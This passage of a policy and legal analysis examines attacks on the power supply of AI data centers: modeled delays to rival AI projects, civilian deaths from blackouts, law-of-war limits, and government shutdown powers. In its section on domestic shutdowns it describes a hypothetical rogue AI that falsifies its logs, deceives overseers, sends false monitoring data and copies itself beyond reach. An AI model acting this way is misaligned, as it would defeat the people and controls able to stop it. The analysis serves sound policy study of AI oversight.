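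That inference might not hold for a sustained campaign. If attacks kept most of a country's AI data centers without power for two years, the chips would still exist but would have lost most of their value. In the example above, where compute triples every year, the country would have planned for nine times as much by then. Chips that made up 90% of its compute at the start would make up only 10% of the planned total when the power came back.

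A severe shortage of grid equipment could have the same effect without repeated attacks, if waiting for new transformers were the quickest way for a utility to reconnect a very large customer. The shortage could also delay grid connections for newly delivered chips, which the model does not include. Developers could respond by building their own power plants, but these need scarce equipment too.

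Both exceptions would require an attack much worse than those in Moore County or Berlin. Because a country's compute is spread over many sites, shutting down most of it would mean damaging much of the electricity system.

### Where the model could be wrong

The model's assumption about software progress is probably the most important one, because better algorithms can make up for lost chips. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and later raised this to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers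 from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The forecasters originally used the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete to predict when it would replace software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also concede that this method had "huge weaknesses". For instance, nobody knew how long the tasks would have to be before AI could replace engineers, and people disagreed strongly about how fast the trend in task length would accelerate. The group now prefers to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

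By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI research had accelerated. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts the speedup from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development.

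Anthropic's code output also suggests that AI is speeding up research. The company reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A company's overall progress may speed up less, since it also depends on how many experiments its chips can run.

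AI progress can speed up in some areas and not others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined an earlier acceleration than the one METR measured, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of its four measures of AI ability, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

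Faster software progress would generally make a delay shorter. A setback equivalent to a year of progress at the old rate would take about nine months to make up at 1.3 times that rate, six months at twice the rate, and four months at three times. But the model already includes some acceleration, so simply halving its results would be wrong. AI also does its research on chips, so an attack that removed most of them would remove some of the acceleration too. The late-2026 evidence therefore makes the upper end of the one-to-five-year range less plausible, but doesn't supply a new range.

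Two other assumptions probably make the modeled delays too short. The first is that the rival keeps racing and spends whatever it takes to stay on schedule. A government might instead decide after an attack that the project was too dangerous to continue, or agree to limits in exchange for an end to the attacks. The second is that private investment doesn't fall. The author expects it to fall, because investors and insurers would be reluctant to fund or cover buildings that another state might destroy. A government could replace the lost money, but compute might grow more slowly while it decided whether to.

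Power cuts might frighten investors less than destroyed buildings, since the chips would survive. But investors would care how often attacks were likely to happen as well as how much each one cost. Several short outages could make a site unattractive even if none did lasting damage.

### What a short delay is worth

A delay of a few days could be enough for people to regain control of an AI system that runs at only one site.

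Negotiations between rival states usually take much longer than a few weeks. A delay that short could help if the two sides had nearly finished an agreement, but not if they still had to work out what to limit and how to check it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how much time states would have to respond to a violation of an AI agreement. It subtracts the time needed to put a response into effect from the time a state would need to catch up. If catching up took 12 months and responding took nine, there would be three months to start the response. As compute grows, catching up takes less time, and this margin shrinks. If catching up took eight months, there would be no margin left.

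The paper also considers a leading state that breaks out of an agreement and gains a decisive advantage after 12 months of full-speed progress. A month-long power cut would give the other side at most one extra month to respond. That might be enough for a government with a response ready, but one still arguing over the evidence would probably need more.

The value of a delay for safety research depends on what researchers can do during it. Much of this research involves running experiments on advanced models, so a power cut could stop the safety work at a site along with everything else. Researchers elsewhere could continue, but a month is short for a field that still lacks reliable methods. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Christiano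 thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, though Mowshowitz notes that many people are skeptical. If Christiano is right about the timing, even one month would be a significant share of the time left. But he wants a pause that lasts until the problems are under control, and no attacker could guarantee that an outage would last that long.

The compute model's author also argues that a delay gained by force would be hard to use well. An attack would convince the rival that the attacker was a serious threat, so the rival would have less reason to be generous if it built superintelligence first. During the delay, the attacker could try to win a race it would probably still lose, or impose inspections that the rival would have strong reasons to evade. Safety research would also suffer, because the rival would probably spread its AI projects among well-protected sites, put them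 under military or intelligence supervision, and concentrate on developing AI that could defeat the new threat.

This is a political judgment that the model doesn't test. The author also mentions another possible outcome, in which China uses the threat of attack to obtain inspections that both sides would have to accept. An attack on power supply might provoke less lasting hostility than the destruction of data centers, because the victim would keep its chips. But it would buy less time, and people who had lost heating or hospital services might still consider it a severe attack.

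In the model, early attacks generally delay a rival for longer, but early on a government has the least evidence that the rival is close to superintelligence. If it waits for convincing evidence, the delay will probably be shorter and the rival will have had longer to prepare. Faster AI research makes this worse by shortening the time between the first clear warning and the point when an attack would be too late.

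States could gain much more time by agreeing to slow down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence. Under an agreed delay, the data centers could keep their electricity and researchers could use the chips to study whether more advanced AI would be safe. Rival governments would have to trust each other or find a way to verify compliance, and an attack on either one's power supply would make both trust and verification harder.

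## Who else would be harmed, and would the law of war allow it?

Attacking a data center's power supply would usually endanger people with no connection to AI, because the same equipment tends to serve homes, hospitals and waterworks. A ten-hour blackout in Spain in 2025 probably caused a few deaths per million people, and longer outages in bad weather have been much deadlier. The law of war would almost certainly forbid attacking the power supply of a purely civilian AI project, but it could allow an attack on a military project's supply if the expected harm to civilians wasn't excessive. The attacking state would also need a legal right to use force, and the aim of stopping a rival from building dangerous AI probably doesn't give it one.

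### How outages kill people

When the power fails, water pumps and heating systems soon stop, and hospitals and care homes have to rely on generators and fuel deliveries. More than 3% of older Americans use electrically powered medical equipment at home, such as ventilators, according to *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* (McBrien, Mork and colleagues, 2026). Many of these devices have batteries that last about eight hours. The woman who died in the Moore County blackout depended on such a device.

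People also die in blackouts because of what they do to cope without power. On April 28, 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours, and officials counted eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) reports that four of them involved hazards such as carbon monoxide from generators or fires from candles.

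Official counts miss deaths that nobody connects to the outage, so Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated the total statistically. They used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without a blackout, and compared that with the actual number. Spain had 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95% credible interval of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of these additional deaths. Portugal had no clear increase.

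Over the full week, the increase in Spain was no longer clear either. Some who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway, though a longer period also adds random variation that could hide a real effect. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, which used Spain's routine death monitoring, found 84 and 83 excess deaths on the two days after the blackout and slightly fewer deaths than expected on the day itself. The two estimates agree well, but they count the same deaths, so the second only partly confirms the first.

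Most other well-studied outages were deadlier. The first three rows of this table come from earlier studies that Konstantinoudis and Riou cite.

| Outage | Circumstances | Estimated effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US, 2003 | Sudden regional blackout in August | Accidental deaths up about 122%, other deaths up about 25% |
| New York City, 2002–2014 | Smaller outages | Up 2% to 6% over one to three days |
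| Tokyo, 2019 | Typhoon | Up about 11% over three days |
| Spain, 2025 | About ten hours in mild weather | Up 2.4% over three days |
| Texas, 2021 | Five days of severe cold | 246 deaths in the official count |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–2018 | Hurricane, then months without power | Roughly 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths |

The last two rows include deaths from the weather as well as from the outage. In Texas, about 12 million people lost power and water systems broke down, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. To separate the effects of the outage from those of the storm, *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared mortality across 1,174 Texas nursing homes that went through the storm, 231 of which reported losing power or water. Mortality was about 0.13 percentage points higher in those 231 homes (95% confidence interval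 0.03 to 0.23). The difference is small for any one resident, but it suggests that the cold alone doesn't explain the deaths.

In Puerto Rico, most residents waited more than 200 days for power after Hurricane Maria, and only nine of 68 hospitals had it back after a month (*Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*). The first official death toll was 64. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) reports that a study for the Puerto Rican government later raised it to 2,975, and that a review of all the estimates arrived at the range in the table. The paper's own simpler comparison, which didn't adjust for the many people who had left the island, found 1,650 more deaths in the six months after the storm than in the same months a year earlier. Deaths from sepsis, diabetes and heart disease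 all rose, partly because people with chronic illnesses couldn't get treatment.

Outages also make many more people ill than they kill. McBrien and colleagues studied 23 million Americans aged 65 and over, comparing each county on days with outages of eight hours or more with the same county on similar days. Emergency admissions for heart disease were 2.0% higher the day after an outage, and those for lung disease were 2.5% higher on the day of the outage. When at least 5% of a county's customers lost power, the increases were 3.1% and 6.7%. The effect on people who lost power is probably larger, since most residents of an affected county usually still had electricity. They found no sign of a minimum length below which an outage was harmless.

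Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power system show how a deliberate campaign can harm civilians. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the attacks repeatedly caused emergency outages that often affected millions of people, according to the UN human rights office's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026). Global Issues' *UN details humanitarian toll of strikes on Ukrainian power industry* (2026) reports the office's count of at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on district heating. Hundreds of thousands of people lost their heating in the country's coldest winter since 2010. *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter* (2026), by the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine, also describes extensive disruption to water supplies in below-freezing temperatures.

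A single attack aimed at one data center would normally affect far fewer people. Spain's 167 excess deaths, in a mainland population of about 45 million, were roughly four per million. At that rate, a ten-hour outage would cause about two deaths in a city of 500,000 and probably none in a town of 10,000. But damaged equipment can leave people without power for days, and the attacker may not be able to choose mild weather. A government planning such an attack should expect some deaths if a large population shares the data center's power supply, and could not rule them out even if only a small town did.

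### Would remote siting spare the public?

Building AI data centers far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would probably reduce the harm from attacks on the power supply but not eliminate it. Fewer people would share the local equipment, and the harm per person may also be smaller. McBrien and colleagues cite studies that found stronger health effects in urban areas. Based on counts from Cowan and colleagues, deaths rose by about 12% among Puerto Rico's urban residents and 7% among its rural residents after Hurricane Maria.

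This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Puerto Rican figures mix the effects of the storm with those of the outage, and McBrien and colleagues had to exclude many rural counties where outage data were too incomplete. Rural outages may last longer because a remote town may have no other route for its electricity, and the small utilities that often serve such places mostly don't belong to the schemes for sharing spare transformers. Residents may also live far from the nearest hospital with a working generator.

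### The right to use force at all

An attack is lawful only if it complies with two separate bodies of law. One determines whether a state may use force, and the other determines what it may attack and how.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. The Security Council can authorize an exception, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so it is very unlikely to authorize force against either of them. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A state may also act with the consent of the government of the country where the data center is. A government could consent if a developer lost control of an AI system, although it could usually disconnect the site itself.

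A state acting against an unwilling rival would have to claim self-defense. Training a model isn't an armed attack, so the state would need to argue that it could act before one happened. Some lawyers reject any such right. Many others accept force against an imminent attack, often using a formula that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. He required the need for self-defense to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

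Preventive force, force against a danger that isn't yet imminent, has much less support. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter. States said far less when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Supporters of preventive force can point to that muted response, but governments may stay quiet for reasons unrelated to the law.

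An attack under MAIM would nearly always be preventive, because its purpose is to stop a rival before it has superintelligence. The attacker's best legal argument would be that "imminent" shouldn't depend only on how soon an attack is expected. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British government, proposed in 2012 that states should also consider how likely and how severe an attack would be, and whether they would have another chance to prevent it. A state could argue that it would be unable to resist a rival with superintelligence, so its last chance to act would come before any attack was visible.

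Bethlehem was writing about attacks that someone was planning, which weakens this argument. A state that merely feared what its rival might do with a new technology could not point to a planned attack. If fear of a future advantage were enough to justify an attack, states could lawfully have attacked almost any major weapons program in history, and the rival could use the same argument against the attacker's own AI project.

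The loss-of-control case is different because the danger doesn't come from a hostile government. Under international law, a plea of necessity can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Necessity can't excuse aggression, and lawyers disagree about whether it could ever excuse a small use of force that falls short of aggression. A state that attacked a foreign data center to prevent a global catastrophe might get sympathy, but it would be relying on unsettled law.

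The UN Charter's ban on threats of force also matters for deterrence. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use it is illegal too. A government could therefore violate the Charter just by publicly threatening a preventive attack on a rival's power supply. If it did attack, the rival might gain the right to defend itself.

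The 2026 war with Iran shows how little agreement there is on when preventive force is legal. The United States and Israel claimed self-defense when they began bombing on February 28. More than 100 experts in international law signed an open letter calling the attack a violation of the UN Charter, as reported in Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *No, Trump is not committing war crimes in Iran* attacked the letter. No court can settle the dispute unless the states involved accept its jurisdiction, so the legal limits on preventive force depend heavily on how other governments react.

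### What counts as a military objective

Once states are fighting, the law of war binds both sides equally, whoever started it. In Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, the legal scholars Michael Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and colleagues explain that whether the law applies depends on the facts, not on what governments call the situation. If one state physically attacked another's grid, the law would normally apply even if both denied being at war.

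An attacker may aim only at military objectives. Schmitt explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This test comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses the same definition.

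A power plant has no inherent military character, so it usually qualifies as a military objective because armed forces use its electricity or are about to. On Schmitt's reading, a plant that supplies a command post can qualify even if nearly all its power goes to civilians. But the attacker must assess each object separately, and can't declare a country's whole energy sector a military objective just because some plants qualify.

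Suppose a company trains a general-purpose AI model for civilian customers, at a site whose substation also serves a town. The substation contributes nothing to military action, so it is a civilian object and no state may attack it, even if the attack would harm nobody in the town.

The rival military's future use of the finished model can help justify an attack, but Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the use will actually happen. His example is the Ukrainian drone strikes in July 2026 on two warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer. The warehouses were contributing to military action if they regularly supplied parts to drone makers, but they were still civilian if they only held ordinary electronics that the military might someday buy. A general-purpose model that an army might license resembles those ordinary electronics. A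 signed contract to build the model into weapons, or a government order to hand it over to the military, would change the answer.

Fear of losing control of AI doesn't make the target lawful either, even though it might be the reason for attacking that people find easiest to defend morally. A system that endangers everyone isn't contributing to the enemy's military action, and preventing an accident isn't a military advantage.

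Now suppose the same site trains and runs models that select targets for the rival's armed forces. The data center clearly contributes to military action, and so does the substation that powers it. The second part of the test is harder, because disabling the substation might offer no definite military advantage if backup power would keep the chips running or if the military could move the work to another site.

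The United States defines military objectives more broadly than most countries. Its law of war manual includes objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil exports that pay for the war. Schmitt and most other commentators reject this definition because almost any productive business could qualify. It would make attacking the power supply of a commercially important AI company easier to justify. But American companies run many of the largest AI data centers, so the United States might not want its rivals to adopt it.

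### Weighing the harm to civilians

Even if the target is a military objective, the attack is illegal if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this, so a commander has to judge it in good faith before the attack, using the information reasonably available.

Attacking the civilian project is already illegal, so proportionality matters only for the military one, where it depends largely on what the site is doing. If the site is running models that direct current operations, cutting its power could reduce attacks the same day. If it is training a model for use next year, the advantage is less direct. Suppose the site holds a quarter of the developer's compute and the outage lasts four days. The developer would lose the equivalent of one day of its total computing capacity, and one or two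 people in the town might die. Those deaths would be hard to call proportionate unless that day of computing mattered a great deal to the war.

An attacker convinced that the project was about to produce a decisive weapon would value the delay much more highly. But it would be weighing a speculative benefit against fairly predictable harm, and the rule requires the advantage to be concrete and direct.

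Lawyers agree that people killed at the substation count and that inconvenience doesn't, but they disagree about other harms. Under the Pentagon's manual, a commander should consider patients who would die "very soon after the attack" because a connected hospital lost power, but may leave out remote harms. Schmitt, Bridgeman and colleagues would also count indirect harms that are reasonably foreseeable, such as failures of water supply and healthcare.

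In Spain, the excess deaths occurred within two days of the blackout, and in the United States, the increase in heart admissions came within three days. Much of the harm from a short outage may therefore come soon enough to count even under the American view. The two views would differ on deaths that come months later, like many of those in Puerto Rico. As researchers publish more measurements of these effects, governments will also find it harder to claim that they couldn't have foreseen them.

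### Precautions and the less harmful target

Attackers must also take all feasible precautions. They have to check that the target is a military objective, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and consider other targets, times and methods that would do less harm. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

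The duty to choose the less harmful target may favor a transmission line that serves little besides the military data center over a power plant that supplies a whole region. But the duty applies only between targets that offer a similar advantage, and less harmful attacks also tend to be less effective. If crews could repair the line within a day, for example, an attacker might argue that attacking it wouldn't achieve enough.

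If the line to a data center also feeds a town and the grid has spare generation, attacking the power plant could do less harm than attacking the line, so the law of war has no fixed rule favoring either target. It does require the attacker to find out who depends on each.

Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* suggests that the duty to take precautions may require an attacker to disable a power plant temporarily, where possible, instead of destroying it. Demanding that an AI site's operator shut it down by a deadline would also serve as a warning, but it would give the developer time to copy its checkpoints elsewhere.

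Nuclear power plants have extra protection because damage to them could release radiation. In Time's *Would Trump's Threatened Attacks on Iran's Infrastructure Be a War Crime?* (2026), Tom Dannenbaum, a law professor at Stanford, calls attacks on them presumptively unlawful. The United States accepts that an attacker must take additional precautions, but not that the plants are immune from attack.

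The defender also has a duty to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as it can. A government that ran military AI from a site sharing its electricity with a hospital would be neglecting this duty, but the attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to patients.

### The dispute over Iran's power plants

The most thorough recent debate about attacking power supplies concerns Iran. In March 2026, President Trump threatened to strike Iran's power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. On April 5 he announced that "Tuesday will be Power Plant Day, and Bridge Day". Two days later he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and a ceasefire followed.

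An Iranian deputy energy minister said attacks between February 28 and April 8 had heavily damaged more than 7,000 MW of the country's generating capacity, about 7% of the total, according to Anadolu's *İran'da, ABD-İsrail saldırılarında elektrik santrallerinin*. Crews had restored more than 2,500 MW of it by early June.

In July, Trump renewed his threat to hit Iran's power plants and bridges (Egypt Independent's *Trump renews threat to hit Iran's power plants and bridges* (2026)). Three days later, during a new American bombing campaign, Iran's energy ministry acknowledged "attacks on power infrastructure" in the south, where people were enduring extreme heat. The ministry didn't say what kind of equipment was attacked (The New Indian Express' *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026)). On July 24, Trump said he was considering "a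 massive attack" (Human Rights Watch's *US, Iran Threaten Attacks on Civilian Infrastructure* (2026)).

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, defended the strikes in *Two distinct reasons striking Iran's power plants is lawful*, a post on his blog Lawfire. He argues that modern armed forces depend on the civilian grid, citing a study of American bases, and that Iran's forces had moved into cities supplied by the same grid. He also relies on the "war-sustaining" view, since the Revolutionary Guard controls a large part of Iran's economy. In judging proportionality, he would leave out remote harms and weigh the rest against the danger that the closed strait posed to shipping. He also says that cutting the power might harm fewer civilians than bombing soldiers stationed among them.

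Dunlap separately invokes reprisal, an otherwise illegal act that a state commits to make its enemy stop violating the law of war. Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilian objects, but neither the United States nor Iran is a party to it. Dunlap believes that Iran's attacks on neutral ships were serious enough to justify a reprisal.

He also sets limits. In Lawfire's *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid*, he defends strikes on "some or even many" plants, but asks planners to consider interrupting the power supply without destroying generating capacity. He calls the threat against a whole civilization plainly illegal. After negotiations resumed, he no longer thought a reprisal was justified.

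Schmitt and his coauthors agree that a power plant used by the armed forces can be a military objective even if civilians use most of its electricity. But Trump had threatened every power plant in Iran, and they argue that attacking a whole category of infrastructure could never be lawful, because some plants would have no military use, and by the tenth or last plant, the additional military advantage couldn't justify the harm. They also reject the reprisal argument, because a reprisal may only aim to stop violations, and Trump wanted to force Iran to accept a deal.

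Dannenbaum focuses on motive. He told the Guardian that Trump's talk of bombing Iran back to the stone age suggested attacks on objects because they support a modern society, a reason unrelated to military action (The Guardian's *Is the US committing war crimes by targeting Iran's civilian infrastructure?* (2026)). He thinks a plant needs a "tight connection" to the enemy's military capacity, according to Fareed's Global Briefing's *Countdown to War Crimes?* (2026). That sounds stricter than Schmitt's test, under which any effective military use is enough. Iran's government went further than either, telling the Security Council that deliberately targeting power plants is inherently indiscriminate, according to Straight Arrow News' *War crime or strategy?*.

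Dunlap and Schmitt both accept that some power plants can be lawful targets, and neither defends attacking all of them. They disagree mainly about how much evidence an attacker needs for each target, whether a plant's economic support for a war can make it a target, and which civilian harms the attacker must weigh. Dunlap's argument seems weakest on the evidence. American bases depend on the civilian grid, so Iranian bases probably do too, but this doesn't show which Iranian plants supply them.

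A state that wanted to stop an AI project would have more trouble justifying an attack under the law of war than the United States had with Iran. It would probably be acting in peacetime, against a project that plays no part in any fighting. It also couldn't call the attack a reprisal, because building AI doesn't violate the law of war.

The effects on Iranian civilians have outlasted the spring campaign. On November 22, Iran began rolling power cuts, typically two hours every one or two days, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network*. The immediate cause was a fuel shortage. Iran was short of fuel before the war too, but The National's *Iran's President works in dimly lit office as power cuts imposed* (2026) links the crisis to strikes in March that damaged gas-processing capacity, which Iran has struggled to restore. An attack on fuel supplies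 can therefore cause blackouts eight months later, and the American manual would let a commander ignore this kind of remote harm.

### Rulings on attacks on power systems

Few international courts have ruled on attacks on electricity. The decision most favorable to attackers came from the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal the two countries set up after their war of 1998 to 2000. Ethiopian aircraft bombed Eritrea's Hirgigo power station in May 2000. In 2005 the commission decided, with one member dissenting, that the station was a military objective. It reasoned that power stations are usually important enough to a country's war effort to qualify, and that losing an expensive new one put pressure on Eritrea to make peace.

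Schmitt criticizes this reasoning because pressure to negotiate is a political advantage, not a military one. If the commission was right, a state at war could attack valuable infrastructure largely because losing it would hurt the enemy, and losing AI data centers would badly hurt an advanced economy. But the commission was considering pressure to end a war already under way, so its ruling gives little support to a state that starts a conflict to slow a rival's research.

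The International Criminal Court has treated attacks on power systems as possible crimes. In March 2024 it issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system in the winter of 2022 to 2023. In June it issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, defense minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the head of the armed forces. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes targeted civilian objects. Even where a facility might have been a military objective, they thought the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive.

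The warrants show that prosecutors can hold individual commanders and ministers responsible for the civilian effects of attacks on a grid, even when some of the targets had military uses. They don't establish that a single attack on one substation would be a crime, because a warrant requires much less proof than a conviction and the campaign in Ukraine involved many strikes over months.

But the court can normally act only if the crime took place in a member state or a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, or if the suspect is a citizen of a member state. Neither the United States nor China is a member, so an attack by one on the other's data centers would normally fall outside the court's jurisdiction.

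## Could a government do this at home, and how does that differ from private sabotage?

A government can order the operator or the utility to switch off a data center on its own territory, so it rarely needs to damage anything. But in the United States, the laws that let officials cut a customer's power deal with electricity shortages, and none clearly covers a dangerous AI system. Physically disabling the power supply would make sense only if no one who could switch the site off would do it in time, and it would still require a lawful decision that a court could later review. A private person who damages the grid for the same reason has no legal authority to do so and commits a serious crime.

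### Ordering the company to stop

A government's simplest option is to give an order to the company that runs the AI. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users. The article summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it. The order was an easy case because Anthropic still controlled its models.

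A bipartisan bill introduced in July would give the Department of Homeland Security explicit power to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Lieu's office, says companies would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop their models. DW explains that they would use technical controls, not a physical switch.

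Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that such proposals leave unclear who decides, what shuts off, and when a shutdown is justified. California and Congress produced more proposals in November, but none had become law by November 23, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, puts cutting grid power last among six responses to an out-of-control AI. It is the least precise and most costly of the six.

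| Response | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | The developer, or the business using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Cut its network access and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
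| Shut down the building | The data center operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet and network companies | Officials miss a connection or lack the legal power |
| Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

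If each of the first five responses had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, all five would fail one time in 100,000. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system could cause several failures itself, by deceiving the people in charge or sending them false monitoring data. In that case the failures wouldn't be independent, and the chance of all five failing could be far higher.

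The white paper's main example is a system that is dangerous but doesn't threaten civilization. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data center. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them. The firm doesn't notice because the system falsifies its logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version.

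Colgan and colleagues chose this case because officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside if humanity were at stake. In a lesser emergency they would probably follow the normal rules, and a slow or uncertain procedure would matter more. The white paper also assumes that the system can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. If it can, cutting the power is unlikely to work, however good the law is.

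### What US electricity law allows

The broadest federal power over the grid is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. In a war or an emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order temporary connections and whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity would best meet the emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the system operates. The law's list of emergencies includes sudden increases in demand, shortages of electricity or fuel, and "other causes". Government lawyers might once have argued that a dangerous AI fell into that last category.

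A federal court made that argument much harder on September 11, 2026, when it ruled that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority by forcing a coal plant to stay open past its retirement date (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, the court limited the emergency power to threats to the grid's reliability that the department itself must address immediately. An AI system that broke into hospitals while the grid worked normally wouldn't meet that test. The ruling is the first in a series of similar cases, and other courts could disagree, but the judges were concerned that a broad reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (Howland, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026).

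Past practice doesn't support this use of emergency orders either. The Congressional Research Service counts 39 events that led to emergency orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026. Weather caused 23 of them, and none involved AI. Nearly all the orders were meant to keep electricity flowing, for example by letting power plants exceed pollution limits. The department has not tested whether it can order a power plant to produce less, and it doesn't appear to have cut off a customer for reasons unrelated to the electricity supply.

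The Department of Energy's recent orders on backup power are meant to turn generators on, not shut them off. *DOE Emergency Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM call on customers' generators in May 2026, citing rising demand and a shortage of electricity. An order on October 12 again allowed PJM to use backup generators as a last resort, according to *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

A section added to the act in 2015 comes closer to covering an AI emergency. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order emergency measures without prior notice or a hearing. Malicious electronic attacks that threaten the grid's reliability count as such an emergency. This power might therefore apply to an AI system attacking the grid's controls, but it would not apply to one attacking only banks or hospitals.

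### The Texas switch

Texas requires much of the equipment that an emergency disconnection would need, but for a different purpose. *S.B. No. 6*, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, requires utilities to be able to reduce or cut off the supply of customers that connect to the transmission system after December 31, 2025. Utility Dive reports that installing shutoff equipment is a condition of connection. Utilities can use it only during firm load shed, when they cut customers off to keep the grid from collapsing. Sites that connected earlier are exempt, as are certain critical industrial customers.

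The law treats on-site backup power separately. During a shortage, after using almost every other tool, the grid operator can have utilities tell large customers either to use less power or to run their own generators, which would keep a data center's chips on. Large customers can also join a voluntary program that pays them to reduce demand, but it requires at least 24 hours' notice, which is far too slow for an AI emergency.

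S.B. 6 therefore doesn't cover an AI emergency, though legislators could reuse the equipment it requires by adding a second trigger and a rule about generators. The state's general disaster law might already help, because it counts a "cybersecurity event" as a disaster and lets the governor commandeer private property in response, subject to compensation. No governor appears to have used this power to shut down a data center, so the operator could challenge such an order in court.

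### Going to court

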